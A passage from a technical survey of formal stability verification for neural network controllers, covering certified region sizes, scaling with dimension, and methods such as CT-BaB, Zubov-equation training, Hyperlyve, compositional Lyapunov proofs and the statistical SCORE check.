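| Pendulum with angle sensor | 4 | 23.4 | 12.23 | 52% | 85% |
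| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 1.35 | 8% | 54% |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 5,429 | 46.95 | 0.9% | 45% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 5,429 | 54.39 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.001 | 0.0000011 | 0.1% | 43% |

The last column gives the width of a smaller box with the same proportions as the original and the same volume as the core, as a percentage of the original's width. Shi and colleagues estimate the certified volumes by laying a grid of points over the original box and multiplying the fraction of points that fall in the core by the box's volume. The stability proof does not depend on these estimates.

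### Why the shares fall so fast

When a system has many variables, a region can fill only 0.1 per cent of the volume and still span a substantial part of the width along each axis. A box half as wide as another in every direction fills a quarter of it in two dimensions, 1.6 per cent in six and 0.4 per cent in eight. The quadrotor's 1 per cent corresponds to 46 per cent of the width along each axis, since 0.46 to the sixth power is about 0.01.

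Because of the same effect, some large ratios in volume correspond to much smaller increases in width. Shi and colleagues report a core with 164 times the volume of the earlier one by Yang and colleagues for the quadrotor with lidar, and 16 times the volume for the six-variable quadrotor. If the growth is spread evenly over the axes, the new cores are about 1.9 and 1.6 times as wide.

The core's shape matters as well. For the cart-pole, the aircraft and both quadrotors, V is a quadratic function, so its sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid that fits inside a box can't reach the corners. In an even number of dimensions d, the largest ball inside a cube fills

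(π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)!

of its volume. That is 79 per cent in two dimensions, 31 per cent in four, 8 per cent in six and 1.6 per cent in eight. Stretching the cube and the ball together along any axis leaves the share unchanged, so the same figures apply to an ellipsoid that touches every side of a box with unequal sides. Even a proof that covered such an ellipsoid completely would leave out more than 98 per cent of an eight-dimensional box.

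A fairer comparison is between each core and the ellipsoid that just fits inside the box. Shrunk to the core's volume, that ellipsoid would be about 72 per cent as wide as the box for the cart-pole, 71 per cent for the planar quadrotor and 72 per cent for the quadrotor with lidar. By this measure the three cores are about equally large. Their share of the box's volume falls from 8 per cent to 0.1 per cent almost entirely because an ellipsoid fills less of its box as the number of dimensions grows. The real cores are probably tilted, reaching further in some directions than in others, so these widths describe their size but not their outline.

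This doesn't mean that the method copes as well with eight variables as with four, because the researchers gave the eight-variable system a much smaller box. If each core had the same proportions as its box, the six-variable quadrotor's core would extend about 35 centimetres from the target position, and the lidar quadrotor's core would extend about 4 centimetres from the target height and 15 degrees in tilt.

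### Who chooses the box?

The certified share depends on a box that the researchers drew before training, so a high share may mean only that they chose the box well. The pendulum's box extends 12 radians, or nearly two full turns, in each direction. The six-variable quadrotor's box allows any tilt up to 180 degrees in Shi and colleagues' paper, but only 90 degrees in the earlier work of Yang and colleagues. If the new core fits inside the narrower box, its share of that box is 2 per cent instead of 1, with the same policy and proof. Yang and colleagues point out that a small box that the core nearly fills also takes less computation to verify, because the verifier spends less time on states that the certificate won't cover.

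Shi and colleagues also set a target for the size of the core. Their training draws random states from the box and adds a penalty whenever the share with V below ρ is under the target. The target was between 60 and 90 per cent for the pendulum and path-following systems and 10 per cent for the others, and they say they made it as large as training allowed. The cart-pole's 8 per cent is close to its target, so the penalty may have had little further effect, but the quadrotors' shares are far below theirs.

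A fixed box can also be smaller than the region the policy stabilizes. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody knows a nonlinear system's region of attraction beforehand, so any training domain chosen in advance is a guess. Their method expands the domain during training to include the trajectories that converge.

The policy may fail from states outside the certified region, but the lack of a proof does not show that it does. The state may converge even though the Lyapunov function V rises for a few steps, or V may decrease but the bounds are too loose to confirm it. Some states are certainly excluded because of the proof method, since Yang and colleagues certified larger regions for the same networks by using a weaker condition.

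The certified share of the box's volume is also different from the fraction of operating time that the proof covers. In eight dimensions, 57 per cent of a box's volume lies outside a concentric box nine tenths as wide, compared with 19 per cent in two dimensions. In most of the volume, therefore, at least one variable is near its limit. A drone hovering in calm air would seldom visit those states, and could spend nearly all its flight in a core that fills a thousandth of the box. Shi and colleagues don't measure the fraction of operating time covered, which would depend on what disturbs the drone.

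When the exact state is available, a controller can check at any moment whether the guarantee applies by computing V and comparing it with ρ, which takes one evaluation of a small function. With lidar, however, four of the eight variables are the errors in the controller's estimates. It can't observe these errors, so it can't compute V. An engineer would have to show separately that the initial errors are small enough for the system to start inside the core.

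### The gap between the model and the machine

Inside the core, the proof applies to a model. The models of Shi and colleagues use time steps of 0.05 seconds for most of the systems and 0.01 seconds for the quadrotors and the systems with sensors. The pendulum model assumes that velocity stays constant during each step. If the pendulum starts at rest, 0.1 radians from upright, with the motor off, its angle in the model doesn't change during the first step, while a real pendulum of the same length would fall by about 0.0024 radians. The proof doesn't account for this small error.

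The decrease condition does leave some room for such errors. Suppose V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, and an error or a gust moves the next state by at most w. Then

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lw.

If Lw is no more than κρ, a state with V below ρ still has V below ρ after the step. The term Lw acts like the small tolerance in the section on the equilibrium, so V eventually falls to about Lw/κ or less. The machine therefore returns to the neighbourhood of its operating point but may not settle on it. In the one-variable example x⁺ = 0.8x with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, a disturbance of up to 0.01 at every step gives a long-run bound of 0.1 on the distance from the equilibrium. The tightest bound is 0.05, because the system contracts faster than κ requires.

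This argument needs numbers for L and w, and it is weak at the sides of the box. The proof also requires the next state to stay inside the box, and if the core touches a side, some states in it may have successors just inside that side. A small disturbance could then push the state out of the box, where nobody has checked V. Yang and colleagues obtained larger regions by letting the core touch the sides, so those regions may tolerate less disturbance than their volume suggests.

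If random disturbances can occasionally be very large, convergence may not be certain from any starting state. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead proves a lower bound on the probability that the system converges from a given state.

### Delay

The margin protects much less against delay. Take the system x⁺ = x + u with the policy u = −x, which reaches the equilibrium in one step, so no policy could make V decrease faster. If each action arrives one step late, the next state is the current state minus the previous one. If the first two states are 0 and 1, the next six are 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, and this cycle repeats forever.

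A proof can include a known delay by treating actions that have been sent but not yet applied as part of the state. One step of delay then adds one variable per motor, so one for a pendulum and 29 for a humanoid with 29 motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that the first deployment of a system called Gallant on the Unitree G1 humanoid had substantial delays because lidar data and messages about the robot's state shared one software pipeline. Sending fewer lidar points and using shared memory reduced the delays. A delay that varies with network traffic is harder to include than a fixed one, because the proof must hold for every pattern of late arrivals.

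### Contact, images and walking

None of the systems that Shi and colleagues certify makes contact with anything, so one set of equations holds throughout each system's box of states. When a robot's foot lands, its velocity changes almost instantly and new forces act on it, so a box of states around the moment of landing includes two different laws of motion. A robot that can use two feet and two hands has sixteen combinations of contacts. How it can move also depends on what it touches. In *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chair, which lets a robot sit down but stops it from stepping backwards, and they note that a load shifts the robot's centre of mass. A proof for such a robot would have to cover the shape of the ground and the weight of the load as well as the robot's own state.

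Cameras raise a similar difficulty. The policy in *FootQuery* (2026), which guides a G1 over stairs and gaps, receives a history of depth images of 27 by 24 pixels. The 648 numbers in a new image add no state variables, because the robot's position and the terrain determine what the camera sees, but the proof would need a sensor formula that covers every terrain. The stored images do add to the state, because they affect the next action. The proof would also have to account for timing, because the policy acts 50 times a second but receives only about 30 new images a second. Some actions therefore rely on an image that the policy has already used.

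The stability condition doesn't fit walking, because a walking robot has no resting state to return to. Its legs repeat a cycle while its body keeps moving forward. The policy in *GaitSpan* (2026) receives a commanded velocity and a signal that marks the current phase of the stride, and both of the robot's feet leave the ground when it runs. A Lyapunov function for this task would have to be zero along the whole cycle instead of at one point, and each commanded speed has its own cycle. If the command changes while the robot is moving, the target changes before the robot has converged to it. A policy that follows a person's movements, like the one Cheng and colleagues trained, may have no repeating cycle.

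### How large are the policies that robots use?

The G1 has 35 degrees of freedom according to *RoMoCo* (2025), a software toolbox for walking robots. Each degree of freedom has a position and a velocity, so the body alone has about 70 state variables. The neural controllers with full proofs in the previous section have at most eight. In the simplified shell model, checking one shell with C = c would take about 10⁴² boxes. Volume shares would also be uninformative, because even the largest ball inside a 70-dimensional cube fills only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of it.

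Policies with memory have an even larger closed-loop state. At each step, the policy of Cheng and colleagues receives 160 numbers: 67 from the robot's own sensors, the previous targets for its 29 motors, and a command that an encoder has compressed to 64 numbers. The next action can depend on the last 187 steps, or almost four seconds, so the history contains about 30,000 numbers. Many are redundant because the sensor readings at one step largely determine those at the next, but a verifier could use this redundancy only by modelling the physics through all 187 steps.

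Another G1 policy, in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its 256 units store two numbers each, so the network's memory would add 512 variables to the robot's 70. A version without the recurrent network saved as much energy, so a designer who wanted a proof could start by removing the LSTM.

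The networks, like the machines, differ greatly in size. The certified policy for the six-variable quadrotor has 74 adjustable parameters. A typical policy for a four-legged robot has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, and the connections between those layers alone have more than 160,000 weights.

The small policies were also trained to make verification easier, unlike an existing robot policy. Shi and colleagues trained each policy and its V together for tight bounds, and Yang and colleagues penalised large weights. Neither team proved stability for a policy already trained for performance. For such a policy, the search for a V might fail because the policy is unstable in part of the region, no simple V exists, or the bounds are too loose, and the engineer couldn't tell which from the failure alone.

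### A certificate for a four-legged robot?

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) describes its policy for a four-legged Unitree Go1 as certified. The policy has the three hidden layers just mentioned and is trained to keep the robot in a handstand on a moving platform. The method needs no resting state because it uses contraction, which means that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other exponentially. A second network learns the distance measure, and training adds a penalty whenever the distance does not shrink fast enough at a sampled state.

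To extend its result from sampled states to all states, the paper assumes limits on how fast the networks and the physics can change, and that the robot never leaves the region covered in training. It also assumes that the equations of motion are smooth, which is a poor description of hands and feet striking the ground. No verifier checks the certificate's condition over the training region.

The main theorem has a more basic flaw. Its condition is that a sum of nonnegative bounds must be smaller than the required contraction rate α, so it becomes easier to meet as α rises. A system that never moves meets it for every positive α, even though the distance between any two of its states never shrinks. The cause seems to be a sign error, since α has a plus sign at the start of the proof and a minus sign at the end.

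The experiments are still evidence that the training method helps. The robot held its handstand within 0.8 metres of its starting point in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which were absent from its training. The paper's results table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes, against 20 per cent for the best competing method, although the text gives an average failure rate of 10 per cent. Neither test result is a stability certificate in the sense of Shi and colleagues.

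### What is a stable core good for?

Tests can include conditions that the stability proofs leave out, such as contact, large deviations and changing commands. Cheng and colleagues started their simulated humanoid from fallen poses and report that it got up and resumed its task in 135 of 136 trials (99.3 per cent). It succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time on 150 recorded movements that involved terrain, such as stepping onto a platform. But these trials cover only the starting states and movements that the team tried. The proof for the planar quadrotor covers every state in a small region, including rare combinations of tilt and velocity that a test might miss.

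Some machines operate almost entirely within a small region. A magnet that holds a ball at a fixed height or a drone that hovers in place has one operating point, and its designers can often estimate how far disturbances will push it. If the core contains that range, with allowance for errors in the model, the proof covers the behaviour that matters to them. A core can also be useful for a machine that travels further, provided a fallback controller takes over before the state leaves the core.

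It would be misleading to say that this certificate verifies the whole policy. The lidar quadrotor's policy also returns actions when the drone is upside down or a metre off course, but the certificate does not cover those states. An accurate claim would name the equilibrium, the region around it and the model, for example that a simulated planar quadrotor with noiseless lidar returns to its target height from every state in a specified region.

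## Which methods reduce the cost while keeping a full proof?

Proof time is the number of boxes multiplied by the time per box. In the simplified shell model, one shell needs (4ᵈ − 2ᵈ)(C/c)^(d/2) boxes, where d is the number of variables and C/c measures how loose the bounds are compared with the margin. A method can therefore save time by checking each box faster, reducing C/c or reducing d. Most recent methods reduce C/c, which lowers the number of boxes but leaves it exponential in d. Dividing the system into parts reduces d, but only works if the parts affect one another weakly.

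### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Most earlier methods, like that of Chang and colleagues, trained the policy and V on counterexamples. When the search finds no more counterexamples, these methods have nothing left to train on, even if the verifier's bounds are still far too loose for a proof.

Two networks with the same output at every state can have very different bounds. For example, the one-variable policy u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) computes −x. Adding the terms w·ReLU(x − 2) and −w·ReLU(x − 2) doesn't change its output, because they cancel, so no counterexample can reveal them. But the verifier relaxes each neuron separately. On the box from 1 to 3, it can bound ReLU(x − 2) below by ½(x − 2) and above by ½(x − 1), which are ½ apart. The errors from the two terms don't cancel, so the bounds on u are loose by w/2 in each direction. With w = 10, the verifier can prove only that u is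 within 5 of −x.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by training on the bounds themselves. Their method, CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound), starts from a coarse grid of boxes. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the worst violation of the Lyapunov condition, using the same bound propagation as the verifier. Each step of this calculation is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the bound. In the example, training would reduce w.

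The training loss averages two terms over all the boxes. The first penalises a box if its bound on the violation is above a small negative number, so that boxes pass with a margin. The second penalises the worst violation that a gradient search finds inside the box. The second term removes real violations quickly, and the first then makes the result provable. After each pass through the data, the program splits the boxes that still fail, along with any that had passed but fail again because training changed the networks.

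When training ends, alpha-beta-CROWN loads the boxes and continues cutting them where necessary. The proof depends only on this last step, so a mistake in training can't produce a false certificate, though it can waste time.

CT-BaB lowers the number of boxes by reducing C/c. For the planar quadrotor, which has six variables, verifying its networks from scratch was about 27 times as fast as verifying the earlier networks of Yang and colleagues. If the whole speedup came from tighter bounds, then under the shell model C/c fell to about a third, since 3³ = 27. The same improvement would divide the number of boxes by 729 with twelve variables. But going from six variables to twelve multiplies the number of boxes by more than 4,000 even when C = c.

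Reusing the training boxes saves further time, but the training program has to store them all and repeatedly recompute their bounds. The quadrotor's training already ended with 29 million boxes. In the shell model with C = c, ten shells in twelve variables would need about 170 million. Shi and colleagues never reached their memory limit, but they list being restricted to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of both their work and earlier work.

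### Estimating the stability boundary with Zubov's equation

CT-BaB trains inside a box chosen beforehand. Li and colleagues' two-stage method (2025) is meant to find how far the region of attraction extends. It uses Vladimir Zubov's theorem about a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, less than 1 throughout the region of attraction and 1 at its boundary.

One way to define W is to follow the trajectory from a state x and add up the squared distance from the equilibrium over all future time. This total is finite if the trajectory converges quickly enough and infinite if it never converges. Multiplying it by a constant a and applying tanh, which turns infinity into 1, gives W(x). Along the system's motion, W then changes at the rate

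−a|x|²(1 − W)(1 + W).

This is a form of Zubov's equation. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, a solution of this equation identifies the whole region of attraction.

Tedrake's system ẋ = −x + x³ has a solution simple enough to write down. From a start at x, the total squared distance is −½ ln(1 − x²), which grows without limit as x approaches 1 or −1. With a = 1, applying tanh gives

W = x²/(2 − x²).

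This is 0 at x = 0, about 0.68 at x = 0.9, and 1 at x = ±1, where the region of attraction ends.

For a neural policy, no formula for W is available, and changing the policy changes W. The first stage therefore trains the policy network and the network for W together. Half of the training states come from inside the current estimate of the region, and half from states where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the region, because the final region for the cart-pole, for example, fills less than 1 per cent of its training box.

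Every so often, the program simulates trajectories from the estimated region and enlarges the training box to include the furthest states that the converging ones reach. It also trains W to satisfy Zubov's equation and to agree with simulations. A full simulation until convergence would be slow, so the program simulates for a short time T and uses the network's own estimate for the rest:

artanh W(x) = a × (total squared distance up to time T) + artanh W(state at time T).

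Li and colleagues found that this helped even with T as short as 0.01 seconds.

The second stage searches for states where W does not decrease and trains the networks to remove those violations, with a penalty for large changes to the estimated region. Alpha-beta-CROWN then attempts the proof. Both stages were necessary in tests on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. The first stage alone produced policies whose sampled trajectories all converged, but a search always found violations. The second stage alone failed the trajectory test, and so did the two stages together when they used random sampling.

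This method gives a larger region and fewer failed training runs, but it does not reduce the computation per box or the exponent, and it may increase the number of boxes. The factor 1 − W makes the margin vanish at the boundary of the region as well as at the equilibrium. In the example, W decreases at a rate of 0.44 at x = 0.7, 0.075 at x = 0.99 and 0.008 at x = 0.999, so the boxes must get smaller and smaller as x approaches 1. Stopping at a threshold below 1 avoids the smallest boxes but leaves out the outermost part of the region.

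Li and colleagues write that even the strongest verifier is hard to scale to higher dimensions because the bounds on the products in the continuous-time condition are too loose. Training has therefore improved faster than verification. For example, their twelve-variable policy has not been proven stable.

### Bounds from higher derivatives

Limits on the derivatives of V can also give tighter bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* builds V from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, followed by a scaling that limits the slope of the whole network. This restricts which functions the network can represent, but it makes limits on the second and third derivatives easy to compute from the weights. The program computes these limits once, before it processes any boxes.

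Suppose the verifier must show that a function F is never negative on a box with midpoint m. Let vᵢ be half the box's width in variable i, and let |v| be the distance from the midpoint to a corner. If K limits the slope of F and H limits its second derivatives, two lower bounds on F are

- F(m) − K|v|
- F(m) − Σ |∂F/∂xᵢ(m)| vᵢ − ½H|v|²

The first lower bound assumes that F falls as steeply as possible in every direction. The second uses the slope at the midpoint and allows only for how much the slope can change within the box. The third also uses the second derivatives at the midpoint and a limit on the third derivatives to cover the remainder. The program takes the highest of the three bounds and, if it is negative, cuts the box across its longest side.

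The margin 0.26x² from the earlier example shows the difference between the two bounds. For x from −3 to 3, its slope is at most 1.56 and its second derivative is 0.52. On the box from 1 to 2, the margin at the midpoint is 0.585, and the midpoint is 0.5 from each edge. The first bound uses the maximum slope and gives 0.585 − 1.56 × 0.5 = −0.195, so the box fails. The second bound uses the slope at the midpoint, 0.78, and the second derivative. It gives 0.585 − 0.78 × 0.5 − 0.52 × 0.5²/2 = 0.13, so the box passes.

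The second bound takes more computation per box but halves the exponent in the worst-case counts given earlier. This is a large gain over a program that uses only a slope limit, which the paper reports was intractable in practice. The gain over alpha-beta-CROWN is smaller because its errors on products already shrink with the square of the box width. Adding third derivatives doesn't lower the exponent again. The third bound still subtracts the whole second-derivative term as if it always lowered F, so its error also shrinks only with the square of the width. Its advantage is that the actual curvature in a box may be far below H, the limit for the whole network.

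The limits also grow with network depth. For one type of layer, the limit on the second derivatives of V is proportional to the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to three triples this limit, which multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 3⁴ = 81 for a system with eight variables. The limits for unconstrained networks grow much faster with each layer.

Engineers could make H smaller by multiplying V by a small constant, since a scaled Lyapunov function is still a Lyapunov function. According to the paper, this saving is partly illusory. Scaling V down shrinks the margin along with the error, so a verifier with a fixed tolerance finishes sooner only because its answer is less precise.

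### Checking V one linear piece at a time

Hyperlyve, the verifier by Yarbrough and colleagues, removes all relaxation error that comes from V by listing the flat-sided regions on which V, a ReLU network, is linear and checking the Lyapunov condition on each one separately.

The program starts with one piece and a list of which neurons are on or off there. At least one neuron switches at each side of the piece that lies inside the region. Updating the list to match gives the inequalities that define the neighbouring piece. The program solves a small optimisation problem to check that the new piece isn't empty, and uses a geometry program to find its sides and corners. It records the on/off pattern so that it doesn't visit the same piece twice, and continues until it has crossed every side.

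For a deep network, the method divides the region one layer at a time. The first layer splits it into pieces, the second layer splits each of those further, and so on. The subdivisions of one piece never overlap those of another, so many processors can work at once without a shared list.

Each final piece needs two tests. The first checks that V is positive at every corner, apart from the equilibrium, which guarantees the same for the whole piece. The second checks the decrease condition, starting with a quick search for a violation. If the program finds none, it bounds the physics and the policy over a box around the piece. The piece may lie at an angle and fill little of that box, so the program then uses linear programming to restrict the bound to the piece itself. If the result is still inconclusive, the program cuts the box.

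The system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function gives a short example. Its equations are ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂. The function V = |x₁| + |x₂| needs four ReLU neurons, and its pieces are the four quadrants. In the quadrant where both variables are positive, V changes at the rate

−x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₂.

On the square from −1 to 1, the product x₁x₂ is at most x₁ and at most x₂, so it is at most their average. The rate is therefore at most −½(x₁ + x₂), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. This single bound is enough for this quadrant, and the other three are no harder. On the square from −10 to 10, the same V fails because the rate at (10, 10) is 80. Hyperlyve's training produced a V with 73 pieces that works there.

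An earlier version of Hyperlyve, by Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, handled only networks with one hidden layer and searched each piece with a numerical optimiser. That optimiser is guaranteed to find the largest violation only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so it could miss one. The current version uses guaranteed bounds instead. Both versions can return a counterexample from every faulty piece, which gives the next round of training more information than a single counterexample would.

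Hyperlyve needs fewer boxes per piece, especially near the equilibrium. V has a sharp point there, so the margin at distance r shrinks like cr instead of r². If the error from the physics over a box of width h is still Ch², the widest box that passes has width √(cr/C). With d variables, halving the distance then divides the number of boxes in a shell by 2^(d/2), or 64 for twelve variables, until each piece needs only one box. With a smooth V, every shell needs the same number of boxes.

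The exponential growth remains in the outer shells, and the number of pieces can grow too. The function |x₁| + … + |x_d| has 2ᵈ pieces, which is 4,096 for twelve variables and about 17 million for 24. Some systems need far fewer, such as the epidemic model, where Hyperlyve's functions had between 46 and 256 pieces for five to ten sites, with no upward trend. Because infection levels can't be negative, a weighted sum of them, which has only one piece, could serve as V if small outbreaks die out. A robot can deviate from its equilibrium in both directions, so a V with one piece would not work for it.

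Parallel processing shortens the running time but does not reduce the total amount of computation. Yarbrough and colleagues state that their method's running time is exponential in the worst case.

### Proving stability one subsystem at a time

All four methods treat the system as a single object with d variables. If its parts affect one another only slightly, a proof can check each part separately and then show that the interactions are too weak to destabilize the whole. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) does this for ten connected oscillators with two variables each, or twenty in total. The oscillators have no controller, so the paper tests neural Lyapunov functions but not neural network controllers.

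The saving in the shell model is enormous. Suppose three other oscillators affect each one. The proof then needs ten checks with two variables and thirty checks of pairs, which have four variables:

| Boxes in one shell | Ten checks of 2 variables | Thirty checks of 4 variables | One check of 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = c | 120 | 7,200 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| C = 4c | 480 | 115,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

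At a million boxes a second, checking the pairs takes a fraction of a second whether C = c or C = 4c. The single check takes about 13 days with C = c and more than 36,000 years with C = 4c. Checking pairs is the only one of the five methods that removes the total number of variables from the exponent. The exponent depends instead on the size of the largest check, and adding another oscillator adds only a few more small checks.

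The parts imply stability of the whole only if the coupling is weak enough. Let Vᵢ be the Lyapunov function of part i, and suppose the checks have shown that

rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ −aᵢVᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼVⱼ,

where aᵢ measures how strongly part i returns to rest and bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measures how much part j can disturb it. The proof needs a positive threshold pᵢ for each part such that

aᵢpᵢ > Σ bᵢⱼpⱼ for every i.

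The state can't leave the set where every Vᵢ is at most pᵢ. To leave, some Vᵢ would have to rise past pᵢ, but when Vᵢ = pᵢ, its rate of change is at most −aᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼpⱼ, which is negative. The same condition guarantees that all the Vᵢ shrink to zero over time.

As an example, let each of ten parts have a two-variable state zᵢ that returns to rest at the rate −zᵢ, and let three other parts pull on it with strength k:

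żᵢ = −zᵢ + k × (sum of three other states).

Let Vᵢ = |zᵢ|². Since 2zᵢ·zⱼ is at most |zᵢ|² + |zⱼ|², the rate of change of Vᵢ is at most (−2 + 3k)Vᵢ plus k times the sum of the three other Vⱼ. With all thresholds equal to 1, the condition is 2 − 3k > 3k, or k < 1/3. With k = 0.1, the ten small proofs combine into one for all twenty variables. With k = 0.4, the condition fails, and the system is in fact unstable, because if all ten parts start at the same point, each one moves outwards at 0.2 times its distance from rest.

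The general formula that Liu and colleagues use is stricter because it relies on a cruder measure of the coupling. In this example, it requires k < 2/9, or about 0.22. Liu and colleagues note that these estimates could be sharpened.

### How the oscillator proof works

Liu and colleagues first train a separate neural Lyapunov function for each oscillator, also with Zubov's equation. They then use dReal to verify a region for each oscillator, ignoring the others. Next, they prove stability near the equilibrium using quadratic functions and the coupling condition above.

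The last step extends this small region outwards. It checks a band around each oscillator's inner set, where Vᵢ is between an inner and an outer threshold, while the other oscillators may be anywhere in their own sets. One check finds a minimum rate at which Vᵢ decreases without the others, and separate checks find the most that each neighbour can add to its rate of change. If Vᵢ decreases by at least 0.6 per second on its own and each of three neighbours can add at most 0.15, Vᵢ still decreases by at least 0.15 per second. With a fourth such neighbour, the guaranteed decrease would be zero and the proof would fail. This calculation assumes that all the neighbours have their largest effect at once, even if no real state allows that. Repeating the step shows that trajectories move from the outer sets into successively smaller ones until they reach the region near the equilibrium.

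Liu and colleagues tested two networks of connections, the second denser than the first:

| Connections | Layers in each Vᵢ | Largest threshold, relative to an isolated oscillator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser | 2 layers of 20 neurons | 27% | 5.1 hours |
| Sparser | 2 layers of 30 neurons | 33% | 10.7 hours |
| Sparser | 3 layers of 10 neurons | 29% | 12.9 hours |
| Denser | 2 layers of 20 neurons | No region verified | 49 minutes |
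| Denser | 2 layers of 30 neurons | 23% | 10.0 hours |
| Denser | 3 layers of 10 neurons | 21% | 9.9 hours |

The hours of computation include many repeated checks, because the program searches for the largest thresholds that pass. Verifying a single oscillator using a network with two layers of 20 neurons takes about a minute. Liu and colleagues write that checking all twenty variables directly is beyond current SMT solvers.

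The proof covers a smaller region, however. If each oscillator's area shrinks to 27 per cent of what it would be in isolation, the combined region for ten oscillators shrinks to about two millionths of its volume, though it is still about half as wide along each axis. Adding connections shrinks it further.

The coupling between the oscillators is also unusually convenient. The force one oscillator exerts on another is a product of two state variables and a coefficient between −0.1 and 0.1. Moving ten times closer to the equilibrium makes this force a hundred times weaker, but makes the force that returns an oscillator to rest only about ten times weaker. The coupling condition is therefore always met in a small enough region. This isn't true of coupling that is proportional to the state, although Liu and colleagues say the condition can always be met this way. In the example with strength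 k, the condition is k < 1/3 whatever the size of the region.

### When is a robot too tightly coupled?

The joints of a robot arm have the less convenient kind of coupling. Yarbrough and colleagues give the masses and lengths for their two-link arm, from which one can calculate how each joint responds to the motors. With the arm straight, one unit of torque at the shoulder accelerates the shoulder by 1.25 and the elbow by twice that, 2.5, in the opposite direction. One unit at the elbow accelerates the elbow by 5.4 and the shoulder by 2.5 in the opposite direction.

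Suppose that each motor simply resists its own joint's motion, with a torque equal to minus that joint's speed, and ignore gravity and the joint angles. Taking each joint's absolute speed as its Lyapunov function, the coupling condition becomes

1.25p₁ > 2.5p₂ and 5.43p₂ > 2.5p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the thresholds for the shoulder and the elbow. The ratio p₁/p₂ must be between 2 and about 2.17. The condition holds, but it leaves almost no room for gravity or for the forces that the moving links exert on each other. Bending the elbow to a right angle weakens the coupling and leaves much more room, so the same arm may pass in one posture and fail in another.

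A robot that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition uses only the size of the coupling and ignores its direction. In the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + kx₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ − kx₁, the coupling shifts magnitude between the two parts without changing the sum x₁² + x₂², so the sum shrinks at the same rate for every k. But a test that uses only the size of k must reject any k above 1, because the system would diverge if both coupling terms were positive. Mechanical links exchange energy in a similar way. In the example above, the arm's total kinetic energy falls steadily, which a Lyapunov function for the whole arm can use but separate functions for each joint can't.

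Some robots don't have parts that are stable on their own. A planar quadrotor can move sideways only by tilting. If we treat its horizontal position as a separate part and assume no tilt, nothing brings the quadrotor back to its target, so the method fails at its first step. The same is true of a cart-pole, where one motor has to control both the cart and the pole.

A neural policy can also create coupling that the mechanics don't have. If one network reads every joint and sets every motor, a change at the left ankle can alter the torque at the right shoulder. A designer could give each part its own small network, but this limits what the policy can do. Another option is to prove a limit on how strongly each joint's reading affects the motors at other joints. Liu and colleagues leave the design of neural controllers by this method to future work, and they call the curse of dimensionality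 in verifying neural Lyapunov functions a significant remaining challenge.

Decomposition suits groups of machines better than a single machine. If ten drones have separate policies and disturb one another only through the air, each could have its own proof with six or eight variables, plus limits on the disturbance from its neighbours. A humanoid is harder to split up because its limbs all connect to the same trunk and its balance depends on how they move together.

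## What guarantees remain when a full proof is out of reach?

For machines such as humanoids, which verifiers can't yet handle either whole or in parts, researchers have developed weaker substitutes that avoid the exponential number of boxes. Each one gives up something that a full proof provides:

| Approach | What it claims | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical certificate | The Lyapunov condition very probably holds throughout a region | The samples reach the worst states |
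| Stability by construction | Every policy in a restricted family is stable | An accurate model and a base controller with its own proof |
| Training for contraction | Trajectories approach one another | The condition also holds between the sampled states |
| Testing | The policy rarely fails | Operating conditions match the test conditions |
| Switching at runtime | The state stays where a certified controller can recover | A certified controller and a start inside its region |

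### Estimating the worst violation from samples

In continuous time, the Lyapunov condition holds throughout a region that excludes the equilibrium if the maximum rate of change of V there is negative. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates this maximum statistically instead of bounding it on boxes. It assumes that a separate local proof covers a small sublevel set around the equilibrium, and it searches the rest of the region.

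The search starts from many random states and moves each one in small steps. Each step moves the state towards higher rates of change and adds random noise so that the state can escape a minor peak. If a step would take the state outside the region, the program moves it back in. The program then divides the final values into blocks and keeps only the highest in each.

Just as averages of many independent samples tend towards a bell curve, block maxima tend towards a family of distributions with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ. The program fits the three parameters and uses this end point as its estimate of the true maximum. It repeats the fit on random resamples of the block maxima and takes a high percentile of the resulting end points as an upper bound. It accepts the region if the bound is negative and the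 data fit the distribution.

Zanotta and colleagues first tested this on a two-variable oscillator whose true region of attraction is known. The sum-of-squares method certified 95 per cent of that region. SCORE accepted 83 per cent with the same polynomial V, at a confidence level of 99 per cent, and 37 per cent with a simpler V that the team trained itself. They then gave several methods ten minutes each on systems of increasing size:

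| Lyapunov function | Check | Largest number of variables accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on Zubov's equation | SMT | 2 |
| Input-convex neural network | SMT | 2 |
| Shallow neural network | SMT | 10 |
| Polynomial | Sum of squares | 20 |
| Quadratic form in a set of simple functions | SCORE | 500 |

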